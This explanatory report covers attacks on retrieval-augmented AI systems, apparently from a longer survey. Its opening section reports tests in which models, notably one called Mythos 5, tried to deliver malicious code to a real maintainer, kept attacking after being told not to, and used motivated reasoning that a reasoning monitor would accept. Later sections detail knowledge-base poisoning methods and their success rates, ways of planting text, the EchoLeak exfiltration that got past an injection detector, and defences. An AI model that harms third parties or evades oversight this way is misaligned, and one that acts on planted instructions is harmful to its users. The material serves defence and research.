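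*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for eight models. The last column shows the main reason each model gave in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
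| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. But Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have been better at recognising the test without being safer outside it. Astra's result could be misleading in the other direction. In 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' responses were fake, and it might be more careful with real ones.

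The researchers also replayed the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. But when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

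A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore does not fully explain the behaviour. The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that allowed it to finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Motivated reasoning also makes such attacks harder to catch by monitoring a model's reasoning, because a monitor that accepts the same arguments will not flag the attack.

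## How a poisoned document changes an answer

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer from a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can write a passage that the system's search will pick. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% with such passages since 2024. In a 2026 test on a more elaborate search system, the same method succeeded less than 20% of the time, but passages written for that system worked about as well as the earlier ones had.

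### How the search picks passages

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages, often called chunks, and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings, so a question about late taxis should get a vector close to that of a passage on claiming cab fares, even if the two share few words.

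When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors' numbers at each position and adding up the results. A higher total means a closer match. The system sends the k highest-scoring passages (often about five) to the model along with the question. It usually also tells the model to answer from these passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer.

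The model receives only the k highest-scoring passages from the collection. If k is five, the passage in sixth place has no influence on the answer, however accurate it is. The score measures only how closely a passage matches the question, so a passage with a false reimbursement limit can score as well as the real policy on a question about the limit.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this weakness into a general method, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker picks a question Q and a wrong answer R, and adds poisoned texts to the collection D. Let Γ stand for all the poisoned texts and Top_k(Q, D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the search returns from the enlarged collection. Each poisoned text P should meet two conditions:

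- **Retrieval condition:** P ∈ Top_k(Q, D ∪ Γ). The search returns P when someone asks Q.
- **Generation condition:** LLM(Q, {P}) = R. When the model gets the question with P as its only passage, it gives the attacker's answer.

The generation condition leaves out the other passages because the attacker cannot read the collection. A text that is enough by itself to produce the attacker's answer will probably still have some effect alongside other passages.

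The conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer, while a convincing false statement might be worded too differently to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means placing one after the other. I is a false statement of about 30 words, written by a language model in the tone of a reference work. The attacker checks whether a model given only I answers R, and has I rewritten if it doesn't. This took between one and three attempts on average. S is meant to raise the text's rank.

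How the attacker chooses S depends on what they know. In the black-box version they know nothing about the embedding model and simply set S = Q, because no text resembles the question more than the question itself. In the white-box version they have a copy of the embedding model, which is realistic because many systems use a free public one. They can then search for the wording with the highest score:

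S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T turn questions and passages into vectors, and Sim is the similarity score. The search starts from the question and swaps words as long as the score rises. The result can be a string of nonsense in front of a normal sentence, which a human reader might notice. The attacker cannot query the model that answers users in either version.

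Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question sets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which come with Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO, which comes with web passages. They attacked 100 questions from each set, planted five poisoned texts per question, and set k to 5. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM 2.

| Question set | Clean passages | Correct answers before the attack | Black-box success | White-box success |
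|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

The black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across all eight models in the study, including GPT-4. Knowing the embedding model helped the attacker little, because a poisoned document that included a copy of the question already ranked near the top of the retrieval results.

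The researchers also tried each part separately. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone filled all five places but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The false statement alone filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the false statement worked as well alone as with the question in front of it, so a poisoned text does not always need that telltale opening.

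Prompt injections with instructions to give the attacker's answer succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for the false statements. The gap was partly because the retriever ranked the injections lower.

These rates are slightly too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. For example, they counted a GPT-4 response that said John Williams, the attacker's answer, wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers read the responses, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

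### Five passages among 2.7 million

One question in the Natural Questions dataset asks when Apple's iPhone SE came out. The correct date is 31 March 2016, and the attacker's false date is 15 April 2015. The attacker adds five passages giving the false date to the collection, which then holds 2,681,473 passages. The five poisoned passages make up about 0.0002% of the total.

If the best genuine passage scores 0.80 against the question, where 1 is a perfect match, and five poisoned passages score between 0.90 and 0.94 because they begin with the question itself, a system that retrieves the top five passages (k = 5) will retrieve only poisoned ones. The model receives five differently worded passages that agree on the date and nothing that contradicts them. In the black-box tests on Natural Questions, poisoned texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages on average.

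Adding ten million more clean passages would not help unless some of them scored above 0.90. Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, and it still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The attacker needs a certain number of texts rather than a certain share of the collection, as with the 250 documents that can poison a model in training. Here the number depends mainly on k, the number of passages retrieved.

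A single planted passage may still rank first, but the other four results are clean. The researchers measured how often the black-box attack worked with different numbers of poisoned passages among the five.

| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
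| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One poisoned passage in five changed about half the answers. A clean passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer, so the model was not necessarily choosing one false statement over four true ones. Before the attack, the system already answered 17% to 30% of the questions wrongly.

The poisoned passages hardly affected questions that the attacker had not chosen. In the black-box test, the system retrieved a poisoned text for only 0.3% of 1,000 such questions, and none of the answers changed. A company that checked its system with a few hundred typical questions would probably see nothing wrong.

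### One document per question

An attacker may have only one chance to add text or worry that five similar documents would attract attention, so later researchers tried to make a single document more persuasive. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's as current. AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, uses an invented chain of evidence and an appeal to authority.

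*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a short story about a correction. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, old cast lists credit Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but newly catalogued contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant played him. Such a story may work well next to genuine passages because it accounts for why they disagree with it, though the experiments did not test whether this is the reason.

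Lu and colleagues ran the attacks on four small models, each with four to eight billion parameters, using one document per question. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one document | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
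| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The rates for PoisonedRAG roughly match those in its original paper for one poisoned passage in five. The other rates suggest that better writing can make up for fewer documents, but the test made retrieval very easy. The researchers searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, they indexed 115 to 127 clean passages, little more than one per question, and the 100 poisoned documents. Nearly half of the indexed collection was therefore poisoned, compared with 0.0002% for one question in the earlier example.

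This also makes the retrieval figures hard to interpret. The researchers counted a hit whenever the search returned any poisoned document, even one written for a different question, and reported a 100% retrieval rate for the Natural Questions attacks. But five passages drawn at random from that collection would include a poisoned one about 95% of the time. The success rates are more informative, because an attack succeeded only if the model gave the wrong answer chosen for that question.

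MS MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 clean passages. The retriever returned at least one of ToxicRAG's documents for only 66% of the questions, yet 61% to 63% of the answers changed. The attack therefore nearly always worked when a poisoned document was retrieved, and most of its failures occurred because none was. A separate test used up to 100,000 HotpotQA passages, only about 2% of the full set.

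ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is also uncertain. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different questions. In a second experiment with the same model and nominally the same settings, ToxicRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is much larger than ToxicRAG's five-point lead over AuthChain on that model.

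### Unknown questions, triggers and an agent's memory

In all these experiments the attacker knew the question beforehand, but its exact wording mattered fairly little. Zou and colleagues planted texts for the original questions, then had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways. The success rate of the black-box attack fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. An attacker who expects employees to ask about the taxi fare limit does not have to guess how they will phrase the question.

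Other attacks target questions the attacker cannot list in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 works on attacks and classed 31 as aimed at a broad range of future questions or at unknown records in the collection. Some of these attacks plant passages that rank highly for a whole subject. Others, such as MutedRAG, plant text that makes the system refuse to answer.

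Several of these attacks use a trigger, as backdoors in model weights do. In BadRAG, the poisoned passages rank highly only when a question contains a kind of expression the attacker has chosen. If the trigger were a company's name, the attacker could change what the system reports about that company without knowing what people will ask. TrojanRAG uses a tampered embedding model that returns the attacker's passages whenever the trigger appears. The victim has to install that model first, so this attack also depends on the model hubs described earlier. An ordinary word is a convenient trigger because users will type it anyway. A rare phrase avoids accidental activations, but the attacker has to get it into someone's question.

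AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) applies the method to an agent's memory. Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and look up similar ones when they get a new task, so they can repeat what worked. This memory is a small knowledge base, which the agent also searches by comparing vectors. AgentPoison adjusts the trigger and the planted records together so that the search returns those records when the trigger appears. The agent then treats the attacker's record as an example to follow, so a poisoned memory can lead to a harmful action, whereas a poisoned policy document might only produce a wrong answer.

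Agents may also be harder to mislead with false facts. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that could write its own queries and search more than once before answering. The black-box attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, well below the rates for a single search. Searching again in different words gives the agent more chances to find a genuine passage.

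### Tests with more realistic search systems

The original PoisonedRAG tests used a simple system that searched short passages once and gave the top results to the model. Many companies split long documents into chunks and add a reranker, a second model that reorders the first search's top results. The first search compares vectors computed separately for the question and each chunk. The reranker reads the question and chunk together, so it can judge more precisely whether the chunk answers the question, but it is too slow to use on millions of chunks.

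*Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks worked only when documents were too short to need splitting. If a split separates the copied question from the false statement, neither piece meets both conditions. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG and two later attacks, RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, with and without these extra steps, and designed their own attack, CRCP. The ranges cover six models and the same three question sets.

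| Attack | Search only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

CRCP's documents repeat the subject and the false answer throughout, so that each chunk still works after the document is split. The researchers then adjusted the wording to score well with a reranker similar to the victim's. Without that adjustment, CRCP's success with GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 56%. The attacker does not need access to the victim's reranker, since public ones of the same general design are available. Very short chunks reduced CRCP's success, but it stayed above 70% in every configuration.

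Reranking may therefore stop an attacker who doesn't plan for it, but the fall to 12–17% is probably larger than most companies would see. The study's chunks were only 128 to 512 characters long, or roughly 20 to 80 words, while other researchers use chunks of several hundred words. PoisonedRAG's original texts, a question followed by about 30 words, should fit whole even into a 512-character chunk. One might also expect a reranker to favour a passage that repeats the question and then answers it. Another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on this result.

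The success rates in the study also include some ambiguous answers. In the search-only test with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, 33% of responses contained the correct answer and 88% counted as successful attacks. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the responses must have counted as both. Some may have given both answers and left the user to choose, which is a milder failure than a confident false answer.

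Retrieving more passages weakens the attack without stopping it. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages (k) to 50, at least nine-tenths of them were clean in most cases, but the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, used PoisonedRAG with the same k and number of poisoned passages against an undefended system running GPT-3.5-turbo, and measured success rates of 87% on HotpotQA, 67% on Natural Questions and 64% on MS MARCO. The two HotpotQA results may differ so much because the teams used different models and wrote their own poisoned texts.

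A larger k also gives a poisoned passage more chances to be retrieved. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, compared 432 configurations and found that raising k from 2 to 5 made the search about 9 percentage points more likely to return a poisoned passage. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how many clean passages are retrieved alongside the poisoned one. The type of search mattered more. Vector search returned poisoned passages about 4 points less often than a search that ranks passages by shared words, and a search that follows links between related documents returned them 17 points less often. The poisoned texts deliberately repeated the question's key terms, which made the word-matching search more likely to return them.

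The same team added a second copy of the clean collection to see what competing true documents do. This pushed the poisoned passage down by about 1.7 places on average, but poisoning the second copy as well cancelled nearly all of this effect. A second source therefore protects a company only if the attacker cannot also write to it.

Some systems check whether each passage is relevant before using it. Zou and colleagues tested two published designs that do this, Self-RAG and CRAG, and the black-box attack's success rate fell to between 73% and 87%. The checks had limited effect because the poisoned passages were relevant to the question.

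More capable models were not much more resistant. In the search-only tests by Nie and colleagues, PoisonedRAG succeeded 85% to 89% of the time against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, about as often as against three much smaller models. None of these is among the leading models of late 2026, and newer ones may be more likely to flag contradictions between their sources.

But the test questions ask about public facts, which a capable model may remember from training and could use to recognise a false passage. In one failed attack, the poisoned text mentioned the usual name of the acetate ion but told GPT-3.5 to expect another, and the model still named the ion correctly. Models often lack this advantage at work. A model won't have learned a private company's reimbursement limit in training, so it can only compare the passages it is given. An attacker who can edit the staff wiki might also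 change the page with the true limit, leaving no correct passage to compete with the false one. None of these experiments allowed the attacker to do that.

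## How attackers get text into a knowledge base

The experiments on poisoned documents started with the attacker's text already in the collection. A real attacker has to get it there, and the difficulty depends on who can write to the sources that the system searches. Anyone can publish a website or edit most Wikipedia articles. Outsiders can send emails and file support tickets, which a company may feed into its knowledge base. Adding a file to a shared company drive requires an account, and changing an assistant's saved memory usually requires some help from its user.

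The attacker can plant a false fact, as in PoisonedRAG, or a hidden instruction, which is a form of prompt injection. A false fact does harm only if someone relies on the answer, but it works even on a system that can only answer questions. A hidden instruction can make a system with more access take actions, such as looking up other documents and sending their contents to the attacker.

### Expired web addresses

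*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies image datasets used to train AI models. LAION-400M and similar datasets list web addresses, each with a caption, instead of storing the images, so everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Some owners later stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can then buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it later see different content.

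At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. A new dataset is not much safer. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though they only returned an error message. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025%) and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time.

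Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one older dataset they found a single case, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

Buying an expired domain also works against a knowledge base if the system revisits a list of web pages to keep its copies current. Suppose the expense agent indexes a page about tax rules from a small accountancy firm. If the firm closes and its domain expires, the system copies the next owner's text into the knowledge base on its next visit. Unit 42 found the same weakness in abandoned account names on Hugging Face. As in the PoisonedRAG tests, a few passages may be enough to change an answer. The company can undo the damage by deleting its copy of the page, which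 wouldn't work for a model already trained on it.

### Wikipedia edits timed for a snapshot

The second attack in the paper exploits Wikipedia's snapshots and requires no purchase. Wikipedia publishes these complete copies of its text on a schedule, and asks people who want all the text to use them instead of copying the live site. It starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is present when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

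The program takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so it reaches each article at about the same point in every run. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that moment to within about half an hour. Timing matters because volunteers may remove an edit made too early, while one made too late misses the snapshot. The researchers estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English edition would get into the snapshot with the best timing. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were above the English figure, partly because snapshots of smaller encyclopedias take less time and are more predictable.

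The researchers calculated these rates from past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that one edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could rewrite, because Wikipedia would block an account that vandalised thousands of articles. The figure is also a cautious estimate for a single attempt, and an attacker could try the same article again.

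For retrieval, the timing of an edit matters only if the company loads a Wikipedia snapshot into its knowledge base. In that case, an attacker who wants to change one answer may need to edit only one article. If the system searches the live site instead, a false edit can affect answers at any time of the month, but usually only until a volunteer removes it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

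An attacker with more resources can publish new sites in bulk. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, found the sites so awkward to use that it suspected they were really meant for software, and it named the tactic "LLM grooming". A developer might collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web.

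Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. The chatbots debunked the story in about 48% of answers, according to The Decoder, and took no clear position in the remaining 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a false claim. Copilot gave 28 of the 34.

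The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its marking rules, and that it chose obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They also say it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test was small, and they asked every question in English on a single day. Neither study measures how often ordinary users see these claims.

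The two teams also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on a wide range of topics. But the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations. All 34 came from questions about narrow claims, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.

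This pattern also fits deliberate planting, because planted pages should do best where few genuine pages compete. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they think it would concentrate on obscure topics, and Pravda translates almost everything. Yet a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without aiming at them. Lawfare also describes the two causes as working together. Alyukov and colleagues' study is more persuasive about the problem's reach, because a user would have to ask an unusual question to encounter it.

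Later tests show that results depend heavily on the question. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of their answers. Claude added a caveat or contradicted the claim in 60% of those cases, and Mistral did so in 20%. Researchers also asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. According to GDI, Russia had not. Mistral stated the capture as fact in some answers and said there was no evidence for it in others.

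In a further test with Claude, GDI blocked 191 sites linked to hostile states. The number of answers whose searches returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. About as many answers agreed with the claims as before, perhaps because other sites had repeated them, though 34 answers are too few to tell.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) provides the best evidence on questions that voters might ask. It examines 18,263 answers collected from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% when it was in Latvian. But only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions, typically on topics with plenty of coverage, so data voids can't be the main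 explanation. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

False claims can also come from openly state-run outlets and from organisations that pose as independent. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human-rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU has sanctioned it. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could spread propaganda, while 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

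Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the EU. It multiplies several rough figures, including one from Google search trends, so an error in any of them changes the total.

### EchoLeak and other ways into company records

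All these sources are public, but a stranger can also add text to a company's own records by sending an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's emails, chats and company files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot disclose private data. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak and made it public in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

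The email's instructions could affect Copilot only if Copilot's search retrieved the email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that the attacker could send one very long email, which the system would split into chunks, each with its own chance of matching something the user asked. Splitting had weakened PoisonedRAG in one experiment, but here it helped the attacker.

Copilot then read the attacker's instructions together with the user's private documents. The instructions told it to copy sensitive data into a web address in its reply. Opening the address sends the data to the attacker's server, and if the address is that of an image, the software may load it without a click. Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, had already seen this method in a dozen products. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack also had to get past Microsoft's prompt-injection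 detector and a filter that removed links.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes an attack on Microsoft Copilot as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The victim did not have to open the attacker's email, but did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, partly because it attempted a fix in April and then found further problems in May.

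Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers. Microsoft runs the service and was in the best position to check, but its statement did not explain how it had checked. The flaw's entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a CISA assessment, dated three days after publication, that lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a commercial product; they do not mean that criminals used it.

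Blocking hidden instructions would not stop a false fact from arriving the same way. If a stranger emails new bank details for a supplier, the message may contain nothing for an injection detector to find. Copilot could later give the account number to an employee who asks where to send a payment, and the employee might trust that answer more than the original email.

Customers can add text to a company's records through support tickets, and the company might add solved tickets to its knowledge base so that its assistant can reuse the solutions. A customer could claim in a ticket that staff had approved refunds after 90 days, and the assistant might later present this to someone else as company policy. A hidden instruction in a ticket would be more dangerous if the assistant could also open other customers' records. The attacker in the Cline case similarly put text in the title of a public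 bug report, although Cline's agent read it straight away instead of retrieving it from a knowledge base.

A shared drive is harder to reach because the attacker needs a stolen account, a careless sharing setting or a job at the company. But a file among the official policies looks more trustworthy than a stranger's email. Researchers have tried this route in an attack called ConfusedPilot, included in a survey by Xu and colleagues, in which planted documents contain instructions for a company's assistant.

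### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations, such as a preferred writing style or the name of a project. Microsoft (2026) found companies using this memory for advertising by putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary of the page, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

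Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The companies didn't need much skill, because a free npm package, CiteMET, supplies ready-made buttons. Its promoters advertise the buttons as a way to get more mentions from AI systems.

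The count covers all attempts to alter memories, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked or whether anyone bought something as a result.

These links have an advantage over instructions in a web page or email, because the text arrives as the user's own request. An assistant trained not to follow instructions in documents may still follow the ones in these links. A single click can affect conversations weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and mistakes the recommendation for the assistant's own judgement. Users can look through the saved entries and delete any they don't recognise, but only if they think to check. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a whole website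 as reliable may do the same with its comment section, where anyone can write.

### Rare attacks or unseen ones

Public evidence that criminals poison private company knowledge bases is thin. The memory links were real, but businesses used them for promotion, and EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. PSM7's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою* reports a warning from Ukraine's digital ministry that a forged file among a company's documents could change its assistant's answers, but gives no example of an attack. The research literature is large but contains little about real cases. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers mainly concern planting material before the search, which reflects researchers' interests.

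Such attacks are probably rare. A criminal with a stolen staff account can read the company's files or send a false invoice directly, without hoping that an employee will ask the right question. Most wrong answers would also earn the attacker nothing, because the attacker profits only when an answer affects a payment or a decision, such as which bank account a supplier's money goes to or which product someone chooses.

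But a false fact would also be hard to notice. The employee who spots a wrong answer will probably blame the model, since models make mistakes, and whoever finds the bad page may simply correct it. To show that an attack took place, the company would need a record of which passages the system retrieved for that answer and who had added them. A hidden instruction that sends data to an outside server leaves a trace in the network logs, so the lack of reported data thefts is better evidence that they are rare.

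The known cases also come from sources that outsiders could inspect, unlike a company's staff wiki. Carlini and colleagues could check who owned a domain because the datasets were public, and Microsoft could count links because they passed through its email service.

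## Defending a knowledge base

A company can keep a poisoned document out of its knowledge base, remove it from the search results, limit its effect on the answer, or track it down afterwards. Researchers have mostly worked on the second and third of these. Most of the attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues begin in the knowledge base, but only four of the 56 defences it covers mainly protect or repair the knowledge base. Two control what enters it, and the other two trace bad answers back to stored documents.

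### Who may write, and where each document came from

If only the finance department can edit the expense policy, and the expense agent answers policy questions only from finance's pages, a stranger's email cannot change the reimbursement limit the agent gives. Restricting sources this way takes almost no computing, but someone has to decide which documents the agent may use for each kind of question, and the agent loses any useful answers in emails and old tickets. Someone who steals a finance employee's password could still change the limit.

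Document provenance is a record of where a document came from, who added it and when anyone changed it. A system can store this record with each chunk of the document and show it beside the answer. Xu and colleagues describe two research designs. D-RAG decentralises provenance records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses a cryptographic record of the source to link an answer to its evidence.

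A provenance record would let an employee see that a supplier's new bank details came from an outside email, not from the company's accounts. After an attack, the company could also use it to find everything else the same account had added. But provenance cannot show that a statement is true, because a false page from an authorised author would also have a valid record.

### Checking what the search returns

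PoisonedRAG passages tend to be packed with words from both the question and the attacker's answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this to tell poisoned passages from clean ones. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. It then calculates a score called Freq-Density:

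Freq-Density = (occurrences in the passage of words that match the question or the small model's answer) ÷ (number of different words in the passage)

Words match if they are close in meaning, so an attacker can't evade the filter just by using synonyms. A poisoned passage with 25 different words and 10 matches would score 0.40, while a clean one with 100 different words and 12 matches would score 0.12. FilterRAG's usual cutoff is 0.2, so it would drop the first and keep the second.

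TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues published in 2026, applies up to three checks:

1. A second embedding model turns the retrieved passages into new vectors. The software sorts these into three clusters and keeps only the largest.
2. The software compares the first 20 tokens of each passage with the question and drops the passage if they overlap too much.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. The software drops a passage that clearly contradicts the remembered answer, unless the passage gives evidence of a legitimate update.

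The third check normally runs only when the first two disagree. The table shows how both defences did against the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers.

| Defence | Question set | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Accuracy with no attack or defence | Accuracy under attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG | Natural Questions | 88% | 3% | 83% | 76% |
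| FilterRAG | HotpotQA | 94% | 8% | 91% | 88% |
| FilterRAG | MS MARCO | 82% | 9% | 86% | 82% |
| TRIS | Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| TRIS | HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| TRIS | MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

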